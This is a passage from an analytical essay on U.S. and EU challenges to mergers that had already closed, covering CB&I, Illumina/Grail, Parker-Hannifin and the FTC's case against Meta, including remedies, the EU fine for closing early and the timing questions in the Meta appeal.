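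The FTC told the court that CB&I had refused to bid on one project and had insisted on supplying complete packages when customers wanted to put parts of the work out to bid. It said CB&I had also refused to separate the early regulatory work from the rest of a BP project, which forced BP to award CB&I contracts for three LNG tanks without competition. The FTC was CB&I's opponent in the case, though its account rests on the trial record. The commissioners never decided whether prices had risen, and Section 7 did not require them to.

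### Rebuilding a company from merged parts

The administrative law judge ordered CB&I to sell everything it had bought. The commissioners went further and ordered CB&I to divide its business into two independent companies, New PDM and New CB&I, and to sell one of them. Once the order became final, CB&I would have 90 days to make the split and six months to complete the sale. Each company had to be able to compete on an equal footing for all four products, though the two did not have to be the same size.

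The best account of the difficulty is the FTC's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Respondents' Petition for Reconsideration* (2005), issued four and a half years after the closing. By then CB&I had combined the PDM divisions with its own. The commissioners wrote that they could not be certain which assets a buyer would need, and PDM's 2001 holdings were no longer a reliable guide.

Much of the problem was that neither company had ever supported itself by selling only these four products. Orders were so rare that CB&I would not cut its engineers or project managers if it lost a quarter of this business, its chief executive testified. The same engineers worked on ordinary oil and water tanks between the big orders. A new company that built only the four products might have nothing to do for months, so the commissioners included PDM's water tank business and a range of other steel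 construction work. They also allowed for the sale of foreign assets if the buyer needed them to compete in the United States. A buyer might already have some of these assets, so the commissioners let the buyer leave out anything that it and an independent monitor agreed was unnecessary.

CB&I objected that it would have to sell more than it had bought, and that its other businesses were not integrated with its American tank business. At trial, its lawyer had argued nearly the opposite, saying that the companies were "fully integrated" at every level and that a company limited to the four products would "wilt like a rose left out too long". The trial argument helped CB&I by making a breakup look impractical, and the later objection would have limited what CB&I had to sell.

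The commissioners had faced a similar problem in 2002, in a case against the engineering software company MSC.Software. MSC had bought two smaller competitors, and three years later their programs were out of date. Returning the old programs would not have restored the lost competition, so MSC had to license its own current version. In both cases the buyer had developed since the merger and had to help its new competitor catch up.

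A hold-separate order at closing, of the kind at issue in the 2026 Nexstar merger, might have avoided much of this. According to the FTC's case summary, *In the Matter of Chicago Bridge & Iron Company N.V.*, the commissioners approved an interim order in December 2004, when CB&I had owned the PDM assets for almost four years, that barred the company from altering them except in the ordinary course of business.

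The final order did not force a quick sale either, because an FTC divestiture order is suspended by law while the company appeals. CB&I could keep the whole business during its appeal, which lasted until 2008. The requirement to sell was still suspended in November 2008, as the FTC (2008) noted in its letter approving the sale.

### What the buyer received

CB&I began looking for a buyer before the appeals court ruled. Its investment bank, UBS, contacted about 20 companies, according to CB&I's *Application for Approval of Divestiture* (2008). CB&I chose Matrix Service Company of Tulsa, Oklahoma, an industrial contractor with more than 3,200 employees. The commissioners approved the sale by four votes to none.

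Matrix received PDM's former engineering office in Pittsburgh, about 70 staff, tools, technical files, and a permanent license to use CB&I's tank technology. CB&I also gave Matrix part of its current tank work, worth up to $20 million according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *FTC accepts CB&I's divestiture proposal to address antitrust concerns*. Much of that work went to Matrix as subcontracts because transferring the customers' contracts was impractical or not allowed. For a time, Matrix could also get services from CB&I, ranging from accounting to welding advice. The FTC kept the monitor on for six months and could extend the term by another eighteen.

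Matrix did not take PDM's fabrication plants, because it already had plants with spare capacity, and it did not want assets unrelated to the four products. The sale was therefore much smaller than the breakup the commissioners had described in 2004, though they had written the order flexibly enough to allow it.

The prices also suggest that the package was small. Matrix Service Company's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2009), gives a combined net price of $15.1 million for the tank assets and an unrelated electrical contractor. CB&I had paid about $84 million in 2001. The two purchases covered different assets, so the difference in price does not measure how much value was lost in between.

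It is also uncertain how much competition the sale restored. PDM had been a separate company and CB&I's equal. Matrix was already in the business and, with a partner, had built the Sabine Pass tanks, the one order that the court thought CB&I might have lost on the merits. The sale therefore strengthened an existing competitor rather than adding a new one. CB&I told the FTC that Matrix would now be on a par with it, but CB&I had an incentive to say so because it needed the agency's approval. The sale also closed at a bad time, during the financial crisis, and Matrix Service Company reported in the same filing that some of its customers were delaying or canceling projects.

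Seven years and ten months is therefore the time from the closing to the sale. Competition in LNG tanks may have begun to recover a few years before the sale, when other builders started to win orders, or it may have taken longer. Customers who bought tanks in the meantime got nothing from the FTC's order, which dealt only with future competition.

### Evanston Northwestern: a merger found unlawful and left in place

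While CB&I was appealing, the FTC was challenging another completed merger, and it cited that case in its brief as proof that such cases still mattered. Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, which owned two hospitals north of Chicago, had merged with nearby Highland Park Hospital in January 2000. The FTC sued in February 2004.

After the closing, the merged group sharply raised its prices to health insurers, which gave the agency evidence it could not have had before. An administrative law judge ordered the group to sell Highland Park. In August 2007, the commissioners agreed that the merger was unlawful but canceled the order. The three hospitals had operated together for more than seven years. Separating them would have been expensive and risky, and patients might have lost improvements made since the merger, such as a heart surgery program at Highland Park.

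The commissioners instead ordered the group to set up two negotiating teams, one for Highland Park and one for the other two hospitals. An insurer could then bargain with each team separately, and the teams could not share information about the talks. The remedy's weakness is that both teams worked for the same owner. If Highland Park asked for too much and lost an insurer's business to Evanston, the group kept the money. An independent Highland Park would have lost it, and that risk holds prices down. The commissioners recognized that a sale is normally the better remedy, and said they would not expect to accept separate teams for a merger that had not yet closed.

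The years between closing and judgment helped the FTC prove its case against the hospitals, because the price increases had time to appear, but the delay also made a breakup harder to justify. A buyer that expects a lawsuit therefore has some reason to combine the businesses quickly, before anyone can order it to stop. This is risky, because the commissioners responded to CB&I's integration by ordering it to give up more than it had bought, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the order. But CB&I kept the whole business for almost eight years and then sold a small part of it, and Evanston Northwestern never had to sell its hospital.

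## Illumina and Grail: closing in 2021 while two regulators were still deciding

On August 18, 2021, two weeks after the FTC announced its warning letters, the DNA sequencing company Illumina bought Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer. The FTC had already sued over the deal, and the trial was six days away. The European Commission, which reviews mergers for the European Union, was still conducting an in-depth investigation. Illumina divested Grail in June 2024, and ten weeks later the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had lacked the power to review the deal.

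Illumina founded Grail in 2016 and spun it off later that year. By 2021 Illumina owned 12 percent of the company. Grail designed its main product, Galleri, to detect about 50 kinds of cancer from the blood of people without symptoms. The two companies did not compete with each other, but both regulators worried that the merger would hurt Grail's rivals, which needed Illumina's sequencing machines to develop and run their own tests. Once Illumina owned Grail, it would have a reason to charge those rivals more or supply them late.

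### How the FTC came to drop its request for an injunction

The companies announced the deal on September 21, 2020. On March 30, 2021, the FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 to challenge it. In a later filing, the FTC (2023) said the commissioners had expected that the companies could close after that date unless a court stopped them. The agency therefore brought two cases, an administrative one to decide whether the merger was legal and a federal one to delay the closing in the meantime.

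According to Illumina and GRAIL's *Respondents' Unopposed Motion for Leave to Amend Answer to Add Affirmative Defenses* (2021), the companies accepted a temporary restraining order until September 20, 2021, on the understanding that a federal judge would hear the dispute by then. The merger agreement was to expire that day, with limited exceptions.

On April 19, the European Commission agreed to review the deal at the request of France, joined by five other countries. On May 20, the FTC announced that it was dropping the federal case. Maribeth Petrizzi, the acting head of its Bureau of Competition, explained in an FTC statement that the companies now "cannot implement the transaction without obtaining clearance from the European Commission". Dropping the case would save work for the agency and the court. The administrative trial would still start on August 24.

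Illumina and Grail wanted the federal case to continue. They warned that the FTC could otherwise kill the deal by reviving the case shortly before the merger agreement expired, according to *FTC's Illumina-Grail Court Case Dropped Despite Cos.' Protest* (Cole, 2021). *FTC gets Illumina-Grail deal challenge dismissed without prejudice by US judge* (Acton, 2021) reports that Judge Cathy Ann Bencivengo held on May 28 that the companies had not shown any legal prejudice. She dismissed the case but left the FTC free to sue again.

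The FTC had made an understandable mistake. It gave up the chance of an American court order and relied on a European rule that Illumina was already contesting. The company had challenged the European Commission's jurisdiction in the EU's General Court on April 28. Petrizzi's "cannot" was true only in the sense that closing would be illegal in Europe. When Illumina closed the deal on August 18, no American order was in force.

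### Illumina's reasons for closing

In its closing announcement, Illumina said it was closing mainly because it expected the merger agreement to expire before the Commission decided. If the companies waited, it argued, the deal would end before any regulator or court had ruled on its merits. Illumina said it could close now, run Grail as a separate company while both reviews finished, and then abide by the results. It added, correctly, that nothing in American law prevented the closing. It also said that the Commission had no jurisdiction.

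Grail's chief executive, Hans Bishop, also made a medical argument in the announcement. Galleri cost $950 and insurers did not cover it. He said that getting the test to Americans a year earlier could save 10,000 lives over nine years. This was a weak reason to close in August, because the promised speed depended on Illumina using its experience with insurers and regulators to help Grail, and much of that help would have to wait while the companies stayed separate.

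The deadline was also less firm than Illumina suggested. According to GeneOnline's *Illumina Completes GRAIL Acquisition Without Approval From FTC* (2021), the companies had already extended it from September to December, and the Commission was originally due to finish before November 29. GeneOnline is a small trade site, but if its dates are right, the original schedule left time for a European decision before the deal expired. On August 11, the Commission suspended the time limit for its review. MedTech Dive reported that, according to the Commission, the companies had failed to provide essential information and still had not done so when they closed. The companies may have helped cause the delay that Illumina cited. They could also have agreed to another extension, though Grail's shareholders might have refused or asked for more money.

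The Commission said in 2023 that before closing, Illumina had "strategically weighed up" the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe if the purchase failed, and had also considered the profits it could make by closing early, according to MD+DI's *EU Fines Illumina Record $476 Million for Gun-Jumping Grail Deal*. (Gun-jumping means closing before the law allows.) Norton Rose Fulbright's *Did Illumina know the record gun jumping penalty was coming* notes that one of Illumina's proxy statements suggests the same comparison.

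A&O Shearman's *European Commission's record gun-jumping fine on Illumina serves as warning* puts the break-up fee at $300 million. The maximum fine was 10 percent of annual revenue, or about $453 million on Illumina's 2021 sales. If *q* is the probability of a maximum fine, then closing was the cheaper choice when

*q* × 453 < 300

or when *q* was below about 66 percent. A company that expected to win on jurisdiction would have put *q* well below that. But this comparison leaves out the purchase price, which was many times larger than either the fine or the fee. If Illumina closed, it would have to pay several billion dollars for a company that it might be unable to use and might have to give up.

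### One closing under two legal systems

Under the standstill obligation in Article 7(1) of the EU Merger Regulation, companies may not carry out a merger covered by the regulation until they have notified the European Commission and it has approved the deal. According to the Commission's *Commission orders Illumina to unwind its completed acquisition of GRAIL*, the obligation is meant to prevent irreparable harm to the market and irreversible integration while the Commission investigates. The Commission can fine a company that breaches the obligation up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. If it then prohibits the merger, it can order the companies to restore the earlier situation.

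Unlike the FTC, the European Commission did not need a judge to stop the closing. It could also pause its review deadline when information was missing, so the ban on closing had no fixed end date. The closing was lawful in the United States but a serious offense in the EU if the Commission had jurisdiction.

That condition was doubtful from the start. The EU uses turnover thresholds to decide which mergers companies must notify, and Grail had no turnover in Europe or anywhere else. The deal also fell below every member state's thresholds. The Commission relied instead on Article 22 of the regulation, which lets member states refer a merger to it. After receiving a complaint about the deal, it had invited them to do so.

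For years the Commission had discouraged referrals from countries that could not review a deal under their own laws. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, it reversed this policy in September 2020, the month Illumina and Grail announced their merger. It did not publish formal guidance until March 26, 2021. The Commission was trying to close a real gap, because turnover thresholds miss deals in which a large company buys a promising start-up that has no sales yet. But when Illumina and Grail announced their merger, they could not have learned from any threshold that they would need the Commission's approval.

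### From the interim measures to the spin-off

For ten weeks after the closing, only Illumina's promise kept Grail separate. On October 29, 2021, the Commission imposed interim measures, which A&O Shearman calls the first in a gun-jumping case. Illumina had to keep Grail separate and viable, and could share almost no confidential information with it. Grail had to prepare for a possible sale.

Illumina also could not favor Grail over Grail's competitors. This rule was necessary because the separated businesses still had the same owners, as at Evanston Northwestern, and those owners would gain if a rival test failed.

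The European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024) describes the European steps, and the FTC's *In the Matter of Illumina, Inc., a corporation and GRAIL, Inc* describes the American ones.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 18, 2021 | Illumina closes the purchase |
| October 29, 2021 | Commission imposes interim measures |
| July 13, 2022 | General Court upholds the Commission's jurisdiction |
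| September 6, 2022 | Commission prohibits the merger |
| April 2023 | FTC commissioners order Illumina to divest Grail |
| July 12, 2023 | Commission fines Illumina about €432 million |
| October 12, 2023 | Commission orders Illumina to unwind the purchase |
| December 15, 2023 | Fifth Circuit vacates the FTC's order |
| December 17, 2023 | Illumina announces that it will divest Grail |
| June 24, 2024 | Illumina completes the spin-off |
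| September 3, 2024 | EU Court of Justice rules that the Commission lacked jurisdiction |
| September 6, 2024 | Commission withdraws its decisions, including the fine |

In 2022, the FTC's administrative law judge found that the purchase would not hurt competition, according to an Illumina statement reported by Reuters. The commissioners reversed that decision in April 2023 and ordered a divestiture. In December, the Fifth Circuit found substantial evidence for their view that the deal was anticompetitive, but it vacated the order and sent the case back because they had applied the wrong standard to one part of Illumina's rebuttal. Illumina announced two days later that it would divest Grail, although no American order required it to at that point.

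Illumina lost every decision in Europe until the last. In July 2023 the European Commission fined it the maximum, 10 percent of its 2022 revenue, and fined Grail a symbolic €1,000. The Commission said that both companies had "knowingly and intentionally" breached the standstill obligation and called the breach unprecedented.

Wolters Kluwer's *EC Imposes Unprecedented Fines on Illumina and Grail for Gun Jumping* argues that Illumina could contest its fine as disproportionate, partly because it had complied with the order to keep Grail separate. That compliance made a practical difference, because Grail was still a whole company when Illumina divested it less than three years after the closing, unlike the business that CB&I had absorbed. But Illumina could hardly claim much credit for obeying measures that the Commission imposed only because Illumina had closed the deal.

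The October 2023 order required Illumina to make Grail as independent and viable as it had been before the purchase. Illumina could divest Grail through a private sale or a stock market transaction, and had to keep paying for Grail's operations until it did so. If it refused, it risked another fine of up to 10 percent of turnover, or roughly $450 million based on its 2023 revenue of about $4.5 billion. It also risked periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or at most about $620,000 a day.

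Illumina chose to spin Grail off. It gave its shareholders 85.5 percent of Grail's stock, one Grail share for every six Illumina shares, and kept the other 14.5 percent.

### The judgment of September 2024 and the fine

The Court of Justice held that Article 22 does not allow a country with its own merger law to refer a deal which that law gives it no power to review. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), notification thresholds are an important guarantee of legal certainty, and companies must be able to tell easily whether a deal needs a review and which authority will conduct it.

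The court annulled only the decisions by which the Commission had accepted the referrals, but everything else in the European case depended on them. Three days later, the Commission conceded that it had lacked jurisdiction to investigate and withdrew the prohibition, both sets of interim measures, the fine and the order to unwind the purchase. The standstill obligation had therefore never applied to the deal, so Illumina had not breached it.

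Illumina never paid the fine in cash. It provided guarantees instead in October 2023, according to its annual report for that year. By the end of 2023, it had set aside $484 million for the fine, including interest and currency losses. When the Commission withdrew the fine, Illumina reversed the earlier charge and recorded a net accounting gain of $481 million, according to its quarterly report for the third quarter of 2024.

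The withdrawal of the order to sell Grail did not return the company to Illumina. Grail was by then a public company with its own shareholders. Wilson Sonsini's *Illumina/Grail* calls the judgment a "somewhat pyrrhic victory".

The case shows how little a company can do if it believes a regulator has no jurisdiction. Illumina sued nine days after the Commission accepted the referrals. The General Court took more than 14 months to rule, longer than the year the merger agreement was originally meant to last, and the final judgment came three years and four months after the suit. If Illumina had obeyed the standstill obligation until then, it would have needed Grail's shareholders to keep extending the deal for years. An invalid bar on closing can therefore still end a merger, because the contract may expire before the courts strike the bar down.

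This is the best argument for what Illumina did, but it would be a bad general rule. In 2021 the law was unsettled, and the General Court at first agreed with the Commission. If companies could ignore the standstill obligation whenever they were confident it didn't apply, it would protect nobody when they were wrong. An early ruling on jurisdiction alone would have been much better for both sides than Illumina either complying with the obligation or defying it.

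### What the attempt cost

Illumina paid $3.5 billion in cash and issued 9.8 million shares. The stock had been trading above $399, so the package was worth at least $7.4 billion. The company also promised about half of the sellers a share of Grail's revenue for 12 years. It still owes those payments, although it no longer owns Grail.

Illumina wrote off $3.9 billion of Grail's goodwill, the part of the price above the value of identifiable assets, for 2022, and another $821 million of goodwill and other intangible assets in 2023. It wrote off $1.9 billion more in the first half of 2024, bringing the total to $6.6 billion. The 2024 figure is for the whole company, but Grail probably accounts for nearly all of it.

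Grail also lost money while Illumina owned it. Illumina published adjusted results, without the write-downs, for its core business and for the whole company, so Grail's loss is roughly the difference between them. For 2023, the whole company's gross profit minus its research and administrative costs, in millions of dollars, was

0.653 × 4,504 − 1,325 − 1,367 ≈ 249

Illumina reported an adjusted operating profit of $885 million for its core business in 2023, which implies a loss of about $636 million at Grail. The same method gives a loss of $595 million for 2022. Illumina reported a Grail loss of $128 million for the last quarter of 2021. If Grail continued to lose money at the 2023 rate in the first half of 2024, its losses over the whole period total about $1.7 billion.

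| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Purchase price | at least $7.4 billion |
| Grail's operating losses | about $1.7 billion |
| Cash that Grail held at the spin-off | $968 million |
| Advisers' fees and similar costs of the spin-off | $53 million |
| EU fine | withdrawn |

The table leaves out the write-downs because they are part of the purchase price, and including them would count the same money twice. The cash comes from a requirement that Grail leave with enough money to operate for two and a half years, an amount the companies set at $974 million. Illumina borrowed $750 million to help provide that cash.

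In return for these costs, Illumina and its shareholders received a company worth little. At the end of September 2024, Illumina's 14.5 percent stake was worth about $65 million. That implies that all of Grail was worth about $450 million, less than half the cash it had held three months earlier. The attempt to buy Grail therefore cost roughly $9 billion to $10 billion, depending on how much cash Grail had when Illumina bought it in 2021. This estimate leaves out lawyers' fees before 2024, the monitoring trustee and the time of Illumina's managers.

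Most of that loss did not result from defying regulators. Grail would probably have lost much of its value even if both agencies had approved the merger. Illumina attributed its 2023 goodwill write-down mainly to a higher discount rate and a fall in its own market value, although the long dispute over Grail may have contributed to that fall.

### Whether the gamble failed or Illumina was right and lost anyway

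Illumina lost more than $9 billion by closing, compared with a $300 million break-up fee if it had waited and the agreement had expired. On that comparison, closing was a terrible decision. Illumina also ended up without Grail, but it would have lost Grail if the agreement had expired too.

Some of this is hindsight. If Grail had prospered, Illumina's shareholders would have received valuable stock in the spin-off, and people might now describe the closing as bold. But Illumina could have foreseen in August 2021 that it might have to fund a loss-making company for years without being able to combine the two businesses, because it had itself offered to keep Grail separate.

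It is also true that Illumina was right about European law and lost anyway, mainly because the Commission's orders took effect while the court cases were still pending. An FTC divestiture order would have been on hold during an appeal, as CB&I's was. In the EU, an appeal to the Court of Justice generally does not suspend anything, and the General Court had put Illumina's challenges to the interim measures on hold until the jurisdiction question was settled. Illumina completed the spin-off 71 days before it won. By the time of the spin-off, an advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, had recommended a ruling in Illumina's favor, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2024).

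However, Illumina would probably not have kept Grail even if the judgment had come a year earlier. The Fifth Circuit had accepted the core of the FTC's case, and the commissioners who would hear it again had already ruled against the company. Illumina announced the divestiture two days after the Fifth Circuit's decision, while its European appeal was still undecided. The European order set the timetable, but after the American ruling Illumina had little reason to resist it. Illumina also probably no longer wanted a business that was losing more than $600 million a year.

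Being right about jurisdiction saved Illumina a fine of about $480 million. It may also help the company's current and former directors. In several lawsuits filed since October 2023, shareholders accuse them of knowingly causing Illumina to close the purchase unlawfully. The directors can now answer that the closing broke no EU merger rule and that no American order forbade it. As of November 2024, the cases were at an early stage, and Illumina denied the allegations.

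## Facebook and Parker-Hannifin: lawsuits after the government had let the deal pass

CB&I and Illumina both knew when they closed that an agency was investigating. A company can also be sued after the agencies have shown no interest in its deal, or have investigated it and stopped, but this seldom happens. In 2017, when DOJ sued to undo part of a merger that the companies had reported to the government, Competition Policy International called such suits "exceedingly rare".

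The best count is still Practical Law's April 2021 survey of 51 challenges to completed mergers, which White & Case cites. Only 6 definitely involved deals that companies had to notify, and 22 are unspecified, so the rate of challenges to notified deals depends heavily on how those 22 divide. If companies notified about 66,000 deals over the three decades, three times the total for the last ten fiscal years, the possible rates are as follows.

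| The 22 unspecified deals | Challenges to notified deals | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None notified | 6 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Same split as the other 29 | about 11 | 1 in 6,000 |
| All notified | 28 | 1 in 2,400 |

Even the highest rate is tiny, but like the average for the warning letters, it combines riskier deals with safer ones. The survey can't show the risk for a merger between the only two makers of a product, because it doesn't count similar mergers that nobody challenged.

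### Parker-Hannifin: an overlap found after the waiting period

Parker-Hannifin, an Ohio manufacturer with 2016 sales of about $11.4 billion, bought the filter maker Clarcor for $4.3 billion. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2017), the companies notified the government in December 2016, and the waiting period expired on January 17, 2017, without a second request. Parker-Hannifin confirmed the expiry date and that there was no second request in a statement reported in Diesel Progress' *DOJ Sues Parker Hannifin*. The companies closed the deal on February 28, and DOJ sued on September 26, seven months later.

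The suit concerned a small part of the deal, filters that remove water and dirt from aviation fuel before it goes into an aircraft. The American airline industry accepts only filters that have passed demanding tests and that the Energy Institute has qualified. The Justice Department said that Parker-Hannifin and Clarcor were the only companies making qualified filters in the United States, and that the merger had therefore effectively created a monopoly.

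An agency would normally move immediately to investigate a merger of the only two domestic suppliers, but DOJ apparently did not know about the overlap. The law firm Cravath writes in *DOJ Challenges Parker-Hannifin's Acquisition of CLARCOR* (2017) that DOJ learned of it only after the waiting period had expired. Another firm, Shearman (2017), infers from the timing that DOJ did not open even a preliminary investigation in the first 30 days, and reports that customer complaints prompted the later investigation. The two companies had combined sales of about $13 billion, so the staff could easily have missed one product line.

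It is less clear what Parker-Hannifin knew. Donald Kempf, a deputy assistant attorney general, said the company had bought Clarcor "knowing that this transaction raised serious antitrust concerns". He did not say whether it knew of an investigation when it closed the deal. If it knew only about the overlap, it didn't close at risk the way CB&I did.

DOJ said that after the closing, Parker-Hannifin failed to produce significant documents or data and did not agree to a satisfactory arrangement for keeping the filter businesses separate. Parker-Hannifin said it had cooperated fully. DOJ's account fits Kelley Drye's point that an agency loses much of its leverage when the waiting period ends.

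Shortly after DOJ sued, Parker-Hannifin agreed to preserve the aviation filter assets of both companies. By the end of 2017 it had agreed to sell Clarcor's Facet filtration business, including the aviation assets, according to DOJ's settlement announcement. Facet had its own brand, and DOJ had sued within months, so this divestiture was much simpler than the one CB&I faced.

Parker-Hannifin kept the rest of Clarcor. It had thought the review was over when the government sued, but it lost only the business that had given it a monopoly. A longer review would probably have required the same sale.

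### Facebook: eight years after Instagram

Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, the second for about $19 billion. The FTC reviewed both deals and challenged neither. In its August 2012 letter closing the Instagram investigation, the FTC reserved the right to take further action.

Judge James Boasberg, who later heard the FTC's lawsuit, wrote that the agency had "approved" both purchases. Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) says that the FTC declined to challenge them, which is more accurate because the agencies do not approve mergers under the HSR Act. Still, the FTC had looked at these deals before deciding not to challenge them, whereas DOJ seems never to have looked into the Clarcor deal during the waiting period.

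On December 9, 2020, the FTC sued Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following year. Forty-six states, the District of Columbia and Guam jointly sued the same day. Both complaints alleged that Facebook had bought the two companies to keep them from becoming serious rivals, and the states wanted a court to make Facebook sell them.

The states relied on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the merger law, and on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolization. The FTC relied only on Section 2. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the agency may have expected an easier case under that section. In a case against Microsoft, the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that a plaintiff need only show that conduct against a young rival was "reasonably capable of contributing significantly" to a monopoly. The FTC might also have been able to combine the effects of both purchases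 under Section 2, while courts tend to examine each merger separately under Section 7. Commentators dispute both advantages.

### Laches stopped the states but not the FTC

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2021) dismissed the FTC's complaint in June 2021 because the agency had not alleged enough facts to support its claim that Facebook was a monopoly. Judge Boasberg let the FTC refile. On the same day, he dismissed the states' merger claims for laches, or unreasonable delay in suing.

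A defendant that relies on laches must show that the plaintiff was not diligent and that the delay harmed the defendant. According to Courthouse News, Boasberg used a four-year guideline from other antitrust cases. Under that guideline, the states should have sued over Instagram by 2016 and over WhatsApp by 2018, so they were about four years late on Instagram and two on WhatsApp.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in *State of New York, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), calling the case "not only odd, but old". Judge Raymond Randolph found it odd because the states complained about an industry that was still growing and innovating rapidly. He traced the time limit to a gap in the Clayton Act. In 1914, Congress let parties other than the federal government seek antitrust injunctions but set no deadline, so judges applied laches, a doctrine from the 18th-century English Court of Chancery.

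The states had sued under that provision, which any person or company can use, and the court treated them like private plaintiffs. *Old, Not Odd*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, says the decision "laid bare the limitations of state antitrust enforcement". A state attorney general who waits for a federal agency to act first may now be too late to sue if the agency doesn't.

Boasberg made clear that laches did not defeat the FTC's case. He wrote that an injunction was still theoretically available against a merger from long ago, as long as the company still held what it had bought. But his remarks about the burden of proof and the remedy suggested that the delay could matter. According to A&O Shearman's *Dual Facebook Enforcement Actions Dismissed In District Of Columbia*, he also left open whether a divestiture would be practical after years of investment and integration. A federal agency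 that sues late may therefore keep its right to sue but get a weaker remedy.

### Why the court judged the market of 2025

The FTC filed a more detailed complaint, and Boasberg let the case proceed in 2022. After a trial of more than six weeks in the spring of 2025, he ruled for Meta on November 18 (*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

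Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC seek an injunction in federal court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg took the present tense literally. To violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a company must hold monopoly power and must have gained or kept it by some means other than outcompeting its rivals. If Meta had no monopoly in 2025, it was not violating Section 2 then, whatever it had done in 2012.

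After the trial, the FTC argued that a court could also act against a past violation that was still harming competition. Boasberg replied that such a law might be sensible but Congress had not passed it. He had read Section 13(b) the same way in 2021, when he rejected a claim that Facebook had cut off competing apps from its software tools. The refusals in the complaint dated from 2013, and Facebook had suspended the policies behind them in 2018.

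The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, namely Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small rival called MeWe. Boasberg found that this definition no longer described how people used the apps. By 2025, only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram, went to content from friends. Most of the rest went to short videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok and YouTube.

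Boasberg also looked at what people did when an app was unavailable. During an outage of Facebook and Instagram in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of Snapchat, which the FTC considered a closer rival. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, its users shifted more of their time to Facebook and Instagram than to any other apps. He concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market.

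| Market in 2025 | Measure | Meta's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With TikTok and YouTube | Time spent | about 30% |
| With TikTok, without YouTube | Time spent | 54% |
| With TikTok, without YouTube | Monthly users | 59% |
| With TikTok, without YouTube | Daily users | 62% |

The figures without YouTube come from an expert whose numbers favored the FTC. Other data, which Boasberg considered less reliable, put Meta's share of time at 42 percent. Courts usually want a share of at least 60 percent before they find a monopoly, and the Supreme Court once held that 64 percent was not enough. Meta's share also seemed to be falling. The FTC would therefore have lost even if Boasberg had left YouTube out.

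Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) overstates the judgment when it reports that Boasberg found the acquisitions did not violate antitrust law. He did not decide whether Facebook was a monopoly when it bought the two companies, or whether the purchases harmed competition.

### What the ruling does to a late challenge

Under this rule, the FTC bears the risk that the market will change both before it sues and during the case. The case took four years and eleven months from complaint to judgment. If the FTC had sued when the Instagram deal closed in 2012 and the case had taken as long, the judgment would have come in 2017, a year before TikTok arrived in the United States. By early 2025, TikTok had more than 170 million monthly users there.

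A defendant in a fast-changing market therefore has a reason to prolong the case, because a new competitor may appear before the judgment. The Fifth Circuit's reason for discounting new competition in CB&I's case applies only weakly to Meta, which could hardly have arranged the rise of TikTok.

Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) calls the timing rule critical to the outcome. But the rule does not apply to every late merger case. Under *du Pont*, a court in a Section 7 case looks at the merger's likely effects at the time of the suit. A Section 7 plaintiff also doesn't have to prove that the company is a monopoly, so the finding for Meta would not have defeated such a case, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FTC would still have had to persuade a judge that the purchases threatened competition, which is difficult if TikTok is a close substitute.

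The FTC could also have used its own administrative process, as it did against CB&I. As Boasberg pointed out in 2021, that process covers a company that "has been or is" breaking the law, and DOJ has its own broad authority to seek injunctions. The 2025 judgment therefore mainly weakens monopolization claims that the FTC brings in federal court. Boasberg found no monopoly, so he never reached the easier standard from the Microsoft case, which may have attracted the agency to Section 2.

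### The appeal in late 2026

The FTC announced its appeal on January 20, 2026. A spokesman told Bloomberg that Meta's market power had been "on full display for everyone to see in 2020", the year the agency sued. In its opening brief in May, the FTC argued that Boasberg should have considered whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the lawsuit, not at the time of trial, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026).

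Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia supported the FTC on the timing question, as MLex's *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC* (2026) reports. Meta answered in August that the agency's reading of the FTC Act was unprecedented and contrary to recent Supreme Court decisions, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief for Meta a week later, before the court had scheduled oral argument. The FTC was still pressing for a reversal in early October, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports, and there is no sign of a ruling since.

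Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* that observers expected the appeal to be hard for the FTC. Much of the judgment consists of findings about how people use the apps, and an appeals court normally overturns such findings only for clear error. The FTC has a better chance on the timing rule, because the appeals court can decide that question of law afresh.

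Winning that point would not be enough for the FTC to win the case. TikTok had been in the United States for two years when the FTC sued, so a court would have to decide whether it was already a close competitor in December 2020. Boasberg's opinions give the FTC some support. He wrote that separate markets for social networking and social media "once might have made sense", and his 2021 and 2022 opinions never mentioned TikTok. But he made no finding about the market in 2020. The FTC would still have to prove that the purchases had protected a monopoly, and then persuade a judge to separate Meta from businesses it has owned since 2012 and 2014.

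### Finality, or time for harm to appear

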